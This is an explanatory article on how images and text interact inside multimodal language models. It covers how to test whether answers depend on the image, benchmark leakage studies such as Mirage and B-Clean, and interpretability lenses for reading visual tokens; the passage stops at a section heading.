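# How language and perception interact in multimodal models, and what this means for interpreting them

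## How images and words meet inside a multimodal model

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in images, sound or video as well as text. Most widely used models return text. For example, a person uploads a photograph, types a question and gets a written answer. These models developed from the image-captioning programs of the 2010s and reached the general public in 2023, when OpenAI added image input to GPT-4. People now use them to parse documents, operate computer screens and control robots.

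Interpretability is the effort to explain a model's output by what happens inside the model. For a multimodal model, the explanation has to account for both the image and the language, which includes the model's general knowledge of what photographs tend to show as well as the prompt. For example, a model might be shown a photograph of an unripe, green banana and asked "What colour is the banana?" The answer "green" very probably comes from the photograph. The answer "yellow" probably comes from the language prior, which is what the model would answer from the words and its general knowledge without the image. If the banana were ripe, both sources would give "yellow", and nobody could tell from the answer alone whether the model had used the photograph.

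### From photograph to answer

The most common open design, the adapter-based model, adds parts for vision to an already trained language model. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, which processes the banana photograph as follows.

Software first resizes the photograph and cuts it into square patches. A neural network called a vision encoder then produces one vector $v_i$ per patch. One of the encoders that Krojer and colleagues used takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each image has 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of tabletop can also contain information about the fruit elsewhere on the table.

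These vectors have the wrong length and the wrong geometry for the language model. A small learned map, the connector, fixes that: $p_i = \text{proj}(v_i)$, where proj is usually a linear layer or a shallow network. The result is a visual token, the vector that stands for one piece of the image inside the language model. Meanwhile a tokenizer splits the question into words and word fragments, and each fragment picks out its own vector $e_j$ from a fixed table. The model's input is the two lists end to end:

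$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, \; e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$$

Here $T_v$ is the number of visual tokens and $T_t$ the number of text tokens. From this point the language model applies the same operations to both, but visual tokens are harder to interpret. A word vector is always a row of the table, so anyone can look up its word. A visual token can lie anywhere in the space, so translating it into words takes a special method called a lens.

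The number of visual tokens limits how much detail the language model can get from an image. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's open-weight model *Gemma 4 31B* offers budgets of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, with low budgets for captioning and high ones for reading small print. If the encoder and connector drop a detail at 70 tokens, later parts of the model can't recover it, so a wrong answer about that detail isn't evidence that the language model ignored the image.

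Inside the language model, each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer is one round of updates to all these vectors; Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

The term $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $m_i^{(\ell)}$ comes from a small network that works on one position at a time, and $a_i^{(\ell)}$ comes from attention, which works across positions. Attention assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to each position $j$ that position $i$ may read. These weights sum to one, and the layer adds the weighted mix of information to the stream at $i$. Because each layer adds to the stream, the vector at any depth is the sum of everything earlier layers contributed. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*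 treats this property as the basis for splitting a model's computation into parts that researchers can study separately.

Two consequences follow for the banana. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so whatever the final answer owes to the photograph must at some layer have crossed from a visual token to a text position by attention. And in a standard language model a position can read only what comes before it. With the photograph first and the question after, which is the order Google DeepMind recommends for Gemma 4, the visual tokens go through every layer without any influence from the question. They are the same vectors whether the user asks about colour, ripeness or the table. Picking out the colour has to happen at the text positions. (Text placed ahead of the image, such as an earlier turn of the conversation, can of course affect the visual tokens.)

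At the last position, the model compares the final vector with every entry in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose "green" gets the highest probability. The model outputs it, appends it to the input and repeats the process for the next word. Later words in a long description can therefore depend on earlier ones as well as on the photograph.

Some designs, such as DeepMind's Flamingo (2022), keep the image vectors out of the text sequence and add extra layers that pass information from them to the text positions. Most open models now put images and text in a single sequence, and most interpretability work assumes this arrangement.

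### What the training loss scores

Training an adapter-based model takes pairs of images and captions. Let $I$ stand for the image, $q$ for an instruction such as "Describe the image", and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the tokens of the caption. The loss that Krojer and colleagues minimise is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(c_k \mid I, q, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

The loss for each caption token grows as the probability the model gave that token falls. The image $I$ appears only after the conditioning bar, and no term measures how well the visual tokens describe the photograph. *Reg3D* (2025), a paper on training models to understand three-dimensional scenes, writes its loss as a sum that likewise starts only after the last visual token. *DV-SFT* (2026) states that visual tokens "receive supervision only indirectly through the correctness of the final text output."

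Training rewards visual content for helping to predict words, and the reward is larger when the preceding words predict the next one poorly. As an invented example, suppose the caption so far makes "yellow" 90% likely as the next word, and a photograph of a ripe banana raises that to 99%. If the next word is "yellow", the photograph reduces the penalty from 0.11 to 0.01. Now suppose the next word is "green", which the text alone made 2% likely, and a photograph of an unripe banana raises that to 90%. The penalty falls from 3.91 to 0.11, a reduction almost forty times as large. Training therefore gives the model little incentive to use the image for ordinary scenes with predictable captions, and much more for surprising ones. It gives no incentive to use a visual feature that captions never mention and that doesn't help predict anything they do mention.

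Such a feature may still be present in the model. Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector and kept the encoder and the language model frozen, so training on captions did not change what the encoder computed. The loss shaped which parts of the encoder's output the connector passed on in usable form. Caption length also matters, because a 167-word caption, the average in their study, makes many more details worth encoding than a five-word label from a web page does.

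Some researchers have added a direct training signal for the visual tokens. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) sorts these attempts into work that improves the encoder, work that pulls the visual tokens towards the outputs of specialised vision networks, and work that makes the model reconstruct the image. In *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025), for example, the model predicts the vectors of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, without using text. The method still uses the ordinary caption loss on a random portion of the training steps, because training on masked images alone would weaken the match between image and language. Anyone interpreting a particular model therefore needs to know which losses it was trained with, because any argument that the model had no reason to keep some information depends on those losses.

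### The encoder may have learned from text already

Many vision encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The training is contrastive, meaning that in each batch the image encoder learns to give an image a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. This trains the encoder to preserve visual differences that captions describe, but not those they omit. SigLIP, a later family that many current models use, is trained in a similar way to match images with text.

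An encoder can also learn from images alone. Meta's DINOv2 does this, roughly, by learning to produce matching vectors for different views of the same picture. Krojer and colleagues paired CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders with each of three language models, trained a connector for each of the nine combinations, and had another model grade the resulting captions from 1 to 10. The CLIP and SigLIP versions averaged 6.8 and the DINOv2 versions 4.4. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an off-the-shelf model with far more training, scored 8.5.

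Krojer and colleagues say the gap is likely due to DINOv2's lack of language supervision. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the three encoders also differ in training data and design. The 4.4 figure is more informative. Neither the DINOv2 encoder nor the frozen language model had learned to match pictures with words, yet a three-layer connector between them was enough to produce captions of some quality. Some of the fit between vision and language must therefore exist in the two networks before they are connected.

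Language can thus shape a visual token before the language model processes it, both in the encoder, if the encoder was trained contrastively, and in the connector, through the caption loss. Either influence could explain why a visual token is easy to put into words.

### Adapter-based and native models

A native multimodal model learns from text and images together from the start of training. There is no finished language model to which somebody later attaches eyes. That is the sense of the term here, but usage varies, and the variation causes real confusion. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, reserve "native" for models that start from scratch, use no text-aligned encoder such as CLIP and can generate images as well as text. They compared six models, which show how the design choices combine:

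| Model | Language model it starts from | How images enter | Loss covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | encoder vectors | text |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | encoder vectors | text |
| Janus-1.3B | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | SigLIP vectors, with a separate path for generating images | text and images |
| VILA-U | LLaMA-2-7B | CLIP-based features, converted to discrete codes | text and images |
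| Chameleon | none | discrete codes | text and images |
| Emu3 | none | discrete codes | text and images |

Discrete codes make an image loss easy to add. An image tokenizer replaces each piece of the picture with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. These entries serve as a vocabulary, so the model can learn to predict the next piece of an image exactly as it predicts the next word. Janus and VILA-U both have an image loss and start from a pretrained language model, so a text-only loss is typical of adapter-based models but doesn't define them. The distinction affects the model's internal representations. Serra and colleagues found that image and text vectors stay separate in Chameleon and Emu3 but mix in the later layers of the other four models.

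Whether native training makes a better model depends on what one measures. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in joining a separate image encoder to a language model. Models without an encoder did better at small sizes and took fewer resources to train. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, kept a pretrained SigLIP2 encoder in every model and varied only when images joined the training. With a fixed amount of data, including images from the beginning protected the model's text prediction, while adding them late improved caption prediction. The advantage of adding images late shrank with the square root of model size, from 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, and did not improve scores on vision benchmarks.

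Liew and colleagues estimated that a model had to train on about 77 text tokens to improve at caption prediction as much as it did from one token of image-caption data. Earlier training on text therefore did almost nothing for caption prediction, at least for the short web captions they used and for models that went on training on such captions. For predicting documents that mix running text and images, however, one token of plain text helped about as much as 1.3 tokens of such documents. This suggests that the words in mixed documents mostly predict one another, and that the model acquires the language prior during training.

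Liew and colleagues' models also show that a "native" multimodal model can have an encoder. Google presents the whole Gemma 4 family as natively multimodal, yet the 31B model has a separate vision encoder of about 550 million parameters. Only the 12B version has no such encoder and instead feeds raw image patches through a light linear layer.

Developers of commercial models often call a model multimodal without explaining how it combines images and text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "native multimodal support for text, vision, and audio inputs" but does not specify an encoder, connector or loss, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers back to it for the architecture. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, has native vision according to the Chinese business reporter 叶 (2026), in *继GPT后，Claude 、Qwen最新模型3D能力提升 大语言模型正向物理世界延伸？*. OpenAI's developer page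 *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as input and text as output, but the account of data and training in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leaves out the architecture. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 specifies that Claude outputs only text, but its training section does not explain how images enter the model.

An outsider cannot tell from these documents whether any of these systems processes images with a contrastive encoder, or whether any was trained to predict images. Most findings about internal mechanisms come from open adapter-based models, so they are hypotheses when applied to a commercial model, and less certain still if its announcement calls it "native".

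### Present, used, reported

Claims about what a multimodal model "sees" tend to run together three statements that need different evidence. For the green banana they are:

- **Present:** the colour is in the model's internal vectors, in the sense that some procedure can recover it from them.
- **Used:** the colour in those vectors affects the answer, so that changing it there, with all else equal, would change the answer.
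- **Reported:** the model writes that the banana is green.

To test whether the colour is present in a model's vectors, researchers usually train a probe, often a simple classifier, to predict the colour from them. To test whether the model uses that information, they alter the vectors and check whether the output changes. To see whether the model reports the colour, they only need to read its text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* similarly contrasts probing, which assesses what a model's vectors encode, with causal tracing, which measures how the output responds to a change inside the model.

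If a model uses information from an image to answer a question, that information must be present somewhere inside the model. But information can be present without being used. The residual stream carries information forward unless a later layer cancels it, even if nothing downstream uses it, so a probe can find "green" in the visual tokens of a model that goes on to answer "yellow". A model can also report something without having used it or even represented it from the image. It may describe a fruit bowl behind the banana that isn't there, because kitchen tables often have one, or correctly call a ripe banana yellow based on its language prior alone. A model can also use information without reporting it. Brown spots on the skin might make it more likely to answer "overripe", while its written explanation mentions only the smell such fruit would have.

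Five claims about multimodal models rest on these statements, and each calls for a test of its own.

1. *The answer depends on the image.* If somebody swaps the green banana for a yellow one, the answer changes to match. This is a claim about use, and it needs no access to the model's internals.
2. *Visual content can be read in words.* A lens applied to the visual tokens over the fruit returns "banana" or "green". This is a claim about presence, and it covers only content that has a word.
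3. *The route from image to answer can be traced.* Researchers can identify the positions and layers through which the colour reaches the answer, and blocking that route makes the answer fail. This is use again, now with a location.
4. *The weighting of image against text can be measured.* The prompt mentions "the yellow banana", the photograph shows a green one, and the model has to go with one of them. Over many such conflicts a tester can work out how often each source wins, and under what conditions.
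5. *Written reasoning reports what was seen.* The model writes that it answered "green" because of the colour of the skin, and the colour of the skin is in fact what produced the answer. This claim ties a report to a use, so checking it takes evidence of both.

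## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

Testers should first check whether an answer depends on the image, because an explanation of how a model used a photograph is wrong if the model didn't use it. For example, a researcher might trace the color of a green banana through all sixty layers of a model, but this wouldn't explain the answer "green" if the model would have given it with no photograph attached. The check takes little work, since the tester only has to change the image, keep the question the same and see whether the answer changes.

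### Five ways to change the image

| Change | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | How far the question alone gets the model | What the model does when it has an image |
| Send a blank image | The same, with visual tokens still in the input | Whether the model is reacting to the oddity of a black square |
| Blur the image step by step | Roughly how much detail the answer needs | Whether an unchanged answer came from the text or from the colours and shapes that survive blurring |
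| Send another case's image | Whether the answer follows whatever image the model gets | Very little, if both images have the same correct answer |
| Edit only the relevant detail | Whether that detail decides the answer | Whether the model failed to register the detail or registered it and overrode it |

A model's result can depend on which wrong image the test uses. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, with several kinds of wrong image. The model answered as if the image supported the question 74% of the time when the image was all black, 38% when it was a real image of the right kind but the wrong case, such as another patient's chest X-ray, and 24% when it came from an unrelated field. An AI judge scored the responses, and human annotators agreed with only about 60% of its positive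 verdicts, so the true rates are probably lower. The prompt also affects the rate. On a smaller set of questions, telling the model to answer directly doubled the overall rate from 45% to 90%, presumably because it left the model less room to object.

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would detect a bad image. A test of whether the image controls the answer should use a replacement with a different correct answer, such as a photograph of a yellow banana in place of a green one. If the answer stays "green" after the swap, the model was relying on the text or on something the two photographs share.

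Minimal edits are the most demanding test. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes a familiar count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the original images, but repeated its old answer for 131 of those after the edit. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, found similar behaviour with classic visual illusions. Models often gave the textbook answer even after the researchers had inverted the illusion in a way that is obvious to people. These edits test what happens when the image conflicts with the language prior. A model that fails them may still respond to larger changes, such as replacing the ostrich with a horse.

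An edit also needs a control, since any change to the image might affect the model's answer. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradict expectations. Degrading the contradicting object could change the model's answer, but degrading an equal area elsewhere in the image did not. This comparison shows that the answer depends on a particular part of the image, which removing the whole image can't show.

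### How much accuracy survives without images

A tester can apply the simplest version to a whole benchmark by running every question again without its image and comparing the scores. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with the images and 65% without them. Dividing one by the other gives 81%. But picking options at random would already score 25%, so chance has to come off both figures:

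$$\frac{65 - 25}{80 - 25} = \frac{40}{55} \approx 73\%$$

About 73% of the above-chance accuracy survives. The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 80% with images and tossed a coin without them would keep 63% of its raw accuracy and none of its above-chance accuracy. (If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", then 60% is the fairer baseline, because a model can get there by always saying "yes".)

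The best-known study of this kind, Stanford's *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three medical and three general benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

These ratios are not corrected for chance, but the paper gives enough detail to correct some of them. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option questions from 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 correctly without images, or 48%, against 76% with them. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio from 63% to 45%, which is still high for a visual benchmark. Asadi and colleagues also state that for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding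 them. Their own counts show that this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, which asks about microscope images, it scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

The prompts encouraged the models to answer by referring to the image as though it were attached, naming the benchmark, and, for the multiple-choice medical and academic sets, requiring them to choose exactly one option. Naming the benchmark alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two sets where the researchers checked this, which suggests that the model had learned something about those datasets in training.

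Researchers fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers beforehand. It must have learned regularities in how the questions and options were written. The radiologists and the frontier models had not had 100,000 practice questions, so the ranking is weak evidence of who can read a chest X-ray. But the result does show that a model can score well on ReXVQA without seeing the images.

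Asadi and colleagues then added a sentence telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro it fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and did not change in two. They infer that the model works in two regimes. When told the image is missing, it guesses cautiously; otherwise it behaves as though it had an image and exploits cues that it doesn't use when guessing. One model and one added sentence are weak evidence for that. The added sentence also asked for a written reason and contradicted the rest of the prompt, and either could have lowered the score. Benchmark designers often look for leaky questions by asking a model to guess without the image. Whatever explains the drop in accuracy, that procedure will miss some of them.

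### Why an answer can survive when the model did use the image

The invented model that scores 80% with images and 65% without could work in at least two ways. It might answer 65 of every 100 questions correctly from the text, whether or not an image is there, and use the image for only 15 more. Or it might read the image every time, get 80 right, and fall back on general knowledge when the image is missing, which happens to be enough for 65. Surviving accuracy is 73% in both cases, so it can't distinguish a model that mostly ignores its images from one that always uses them. The ripe banana poses the same problem, since "yellow" could come from the image or from general knowledge.

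Swapping the images would distinguish the two models. The second model's answers would change to match the new images on nearly every question, while the first model's would do so on only a few.

There is also a reason to expect behaviour without an image to be a poor guide to behaviour with one. Training gives a model little incentive to use an image when the words already predict the answer, and Ahmed and colleagues quantify that incentive. For an answer $A$, an image $V$ and a question $Q$, it is the gap in loss between the best possible model that ignores images and the best possible model overall:

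$$\text{loss}_{\text{text only}} - \text{loss}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and $I(A; V \mid Q)$ is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Ordinary training data also contain no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't cover these cases, and a no-image test puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for.

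Their experiments fit this account. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with their correct images raised the rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 96%. They then trained it on blank and wrong images as well, with a refusal as the target response. Over four training runs, the rate on the main test fell from 45% to an average of 9%, while accuracy with the correct images stayed between 46% and 53%, against 47% before. The model's willingness to answer without evidence had changed enormously and its ability to answer with evidence had barely moved, so the first is not a measure of the second. (There was a price: the model now wrongly declined about 15% of valid images, up from 3%.)

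Blurring tests raise the same problem less obviously. Zhou and colleagues ran three small open models on twelve question-answering benchmarks at eight levels of blur, from no blur to blur strong enough to remove all object outlines. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level, which excludes answers that changed and later changed back by chance. At the strongest blur, 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers had never changed, compared with 29% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B. These unchanged answers were about as accurate as the models' answers to the sharp images.

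On RePOPE, which asks whether some object is in a picture, accuracy over all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8% when the images lost detail. About half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the benchmark gives credit for answers that don't respond to the missing detail. But a model that does use the image could produce nearly the same results. Suppose it reads every sharp image correctly and says "no" whenever it can't make anything out. If half the correct answers are "no", then about half its answers never change, those answers are as accurate as its answers to sharp images, and its overall accuracy drops to around 50%. The unchanged answers may just be the ones where the default "no" matched the model's answer to the sharp image.

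Removing an image and degrading it can lead to opposite conclusions about how much a model depends on it. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), seven models fell almost to chance on three benchmarks when the researchers removed the images, so the questions alone were little help. But most of the models stayed well above chance when the researchers blacked out much of each image or mixed it with noise, which means that they needed only a rough version of the image for many questions.

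### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that require sight. Each candidate model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The tester deletes every question that any model answered correctly, then scores all the models, with images, on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as candidates, this removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1% and dropped behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed at 68%.

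B-Clean deletes questions that models guess correctly by luck, so its deletions don't show that three quarters of the questions leak their answers. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions with no clues, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.75^3 = 58\%$ of them. Real models make correlated guesses, which lowers the figure, but a large share of the questions B-Clean deletes are probably sound. Running each model several times without images, and deleting only the questions it consistently gets right, would save many of these sound questions.

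The filter also biases the remaining questions, because it keeps exactly those that every model answered wrong without the image. With the images attached, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% or so expected from random choice among five options. A likely explanation is that it often repeated the wrong answer the text had suggested, even though it now had the image. If so, this score is better evidence of a model neglecting its images than any of the surviving-accuracy figures, although it covers only one model and only microscopy. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

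### Two kinds of answer without an image

A model that answers a visual question without an image might infer the answer from the wording, or it might represent an image that isn't there and answer from that. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call these "textual biases" and "spurious images", and looked for traces of both in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

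To label the responses, they first had the model answer each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, said it couldn't answer. They set aside the rest. They also had another model reword each question four times, and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. Such pairs share an image and a topic, so a probe has fewer superficial differences to rely on.

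The next step was to train linear probes to predict the label from the model's vectors, with the image present. For comparison, a text classifier was used to predict the label from the words of the response. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model and method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, probe on the residual stream | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| Ovis, words of the response | 62% | 58% | 67% |
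| Qwen3-VL, probe on the residual stream | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL, words of the response | 59% | 55% | 45% |

The vectors contain some information that the words don't, most clearly on VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions. Elsewhere the advantage is often small. A different probe, trained on the difference between the vectors with and without the image, reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD. However, the label depends on how the model responded without the image, and the probe's input includes vectors from that response, so the probe may have learned little more than to recognise a refusal.

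The argument for two kinds rests on the differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the question text $Q$ raises the model's probability for the correct answer $a^*$, compared with a bare prompt $Q_\emptyset$ such as "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which, with natural logarithms, means that the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. The average was 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The text therefore made the correct answer less likely on VQA-RAD, but the model still produced many mirage-like responses there. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the model mostly relies on spurious images on VQA-RAD and that the other two benchmarks mix both kinds, which would also explain why a single probe does worse on them.

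If the distinction is right, rewriting questions to remove textual clues will fix only one of the two problems. The distinction is still a hypothesis, though, and the evidence for it is correlational. VQA-RAD differs from the other benchmarks in length and format as well as in how much its questions reveal. The labels also count a model as mirage-like when it reads the image correctly but arrives at the answer it would have guessed anyway. Settling the matter would require showing that altering the supposed spurious image inside the model changes the answer.

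### Models that do not see, or benchmarks that leak

People have drawn two conclusions from these results. One is that the models don't really see. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the Stanford paper "damning" and took the chest X-ray result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The other is that the benchmarks contain clues to their answers, and that it is reasonable for a model to use them. The chest X-ray result supports the second conclusion, because testing a model with no visual input can reveal a flaw in the benchmark but not how other models see.

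One way to separate the influence of the image from that of the question's wording is to keep the image and vary the question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) pairs each of 540 images with four questions that reveal different amounts of information. All eleven models did worse on the version that depended most on the image, and open models did worst. So part of the models' usual scores came from the wording.

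The strongest evidence that models can see comes from new questions that have mostly been kept private, which limits leaks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, 58% of them with images, and about four fifths of the set is private. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order, and nobody could guess the five colours from the question's text. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Even if all their mistakes were on questions with images, each model would have answered at least 92% of those questions correctly, far more than a model that couldn't see would.

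The same study found that models are still weakest at vision. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. Extra reasoning barely helped with vision. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest reliability score by 3 points on vision tasks, compared with 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks. But most of these errors don't look like those of a model that ignores its images. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element, as you would expect from miscounting. Only 8% of wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 perception questions that people find easy. In *FlowBench* (2026), however, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about the relative positions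 of objects, compared with 87% for people, although the model and the people saw different subsets of the questions.

The best current models do see, and several popular benchmarks do leak answers. Neither fact settles whether the small open models used in most interpretability research rely on the image, and the three-legged ostrich example shows that such a model can miss the very detail the question is about. Anyone planning to trace how one of these models gets from image to answer should first change the relevant detail in each test image and keep only the cases where the answer changes to match. In the other cases, the answer may not depend on the image.

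## Reading visual tokens as words

A model that calls a green banana yellow may still encode green in its visual tokens. You can't tell from the answer alone, so researchers use a lens to read the tokens. If the lens returns "banana" for a patch of the photograph, the vector for that patch resembles something the model associates with the word "banana". This is evidence that the content is present, but not that the model uses it.

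### Four lenses

The lenses share a procedure, which Krojer and colleagues described when they introduced their own lens, LatentLens. Each lens takes the vector $h$ of one visual token at one layer, compares it with a reference vector for every candidate word, and returns the highest-scoring words, usually five or ten. The lenses differ mainly in where the reference vectors come from.

The embedding lens takes them from the table of word vectors at the model's input. Its score for a word $w$ with vector $e_w$ is the cosine similarity:

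$$\cos(h, e_w) = \frac{h \cdot e_w}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_w \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist published in 2020, uses the other end of the model. A language model picks its next word by multiplying its final vector by a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies this last step early, to a vector from a middle layer $\ell$:

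$$\text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the model uses $W_U$ to predict the next word, the logit lens tends to return what would come next rather than what the token represents. In an image that contained printed words, LatentLens read one visual token as "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", both of which could follow "couch".

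LatentLens compares visual tokens with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs, through each language model as text. They stored the words' vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry. To read a visual token, they computed its cosine similarity with every stored vector and returned the closest ones with the phrases they came from. For a patch of a church tower, one result was "large tower with clocks". The matching vector was for the word "clocks", and it reflected the preceding words "large tower with" but no later ones.

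The Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic, where Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, based it on what a vector tends to make the model say. If somebody nudges the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final-layer vectors at $t$ and at all later positions shift slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the shift in each final coordinate per unit of change in each coordinate of $h_\ell$. Averaging it over positions and over a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer:

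$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; s \ge t}{\text{average}} \;\; \frac{\partial h_L(s)}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $L$ is the final layer, and $s$ is $t$ or a later position.

The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and finishes as the model would:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

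The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps a vector's general tendency to make a word more likely. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

An invented example with two coordinates shows what the extra matrix does. Suppose that at the final layer the first coordinate stands for "green" and the second for "table", and that the layers after layer 10 on average swap the two. A visual token at layer 10 has the vector (0, 2). The logit lens scores it as it stands and returns "table". The Jacobian lens first computes

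$$J_{10}\, h = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and returns "green", which is the word this vector would in fact tend to produce.

| Lens | What it assumes | Preparation | Each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | A visual token resembles a word that has no context yet | None | One comparison per vocabulary entry |
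| Logit lens | Layer $\ell$ uses the same coordinates as the final layer | None | One matrix multiplication |
| LatentLens | The stored phrases mention the kind of thing in the picture | About 13 hours and 26 GB per language model | About 29 milliseconds per image |
| Jacobian lens | An average effect over ordinary prompts also holds for this token | Gradients over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens | Two matrix multiplications |

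Two of the lenses can work with much less preparation. In a test on three models, LatentLens made 67% of tokens readable with a random 1% of the stored vectors (250 MB), compared with 72% with all of them. The Jacobian lens needs one backward pass per coordinate for each prompt, or about four million passes for a model with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it beat the logit lens with only ten prompts. All four lenses need the model's weights or internal vectors, so outsiders can't use them on a commercial model.

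The two older lenses and the Jacobian lens can return only single vocabulary entries. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, they return only a fragment of it. For example, the Jacobian lens returned "phot" for "photosynthesis". LatentLens can join the pieces of a word because it has the whole phrase.

### How many visual tokens the lenses can read

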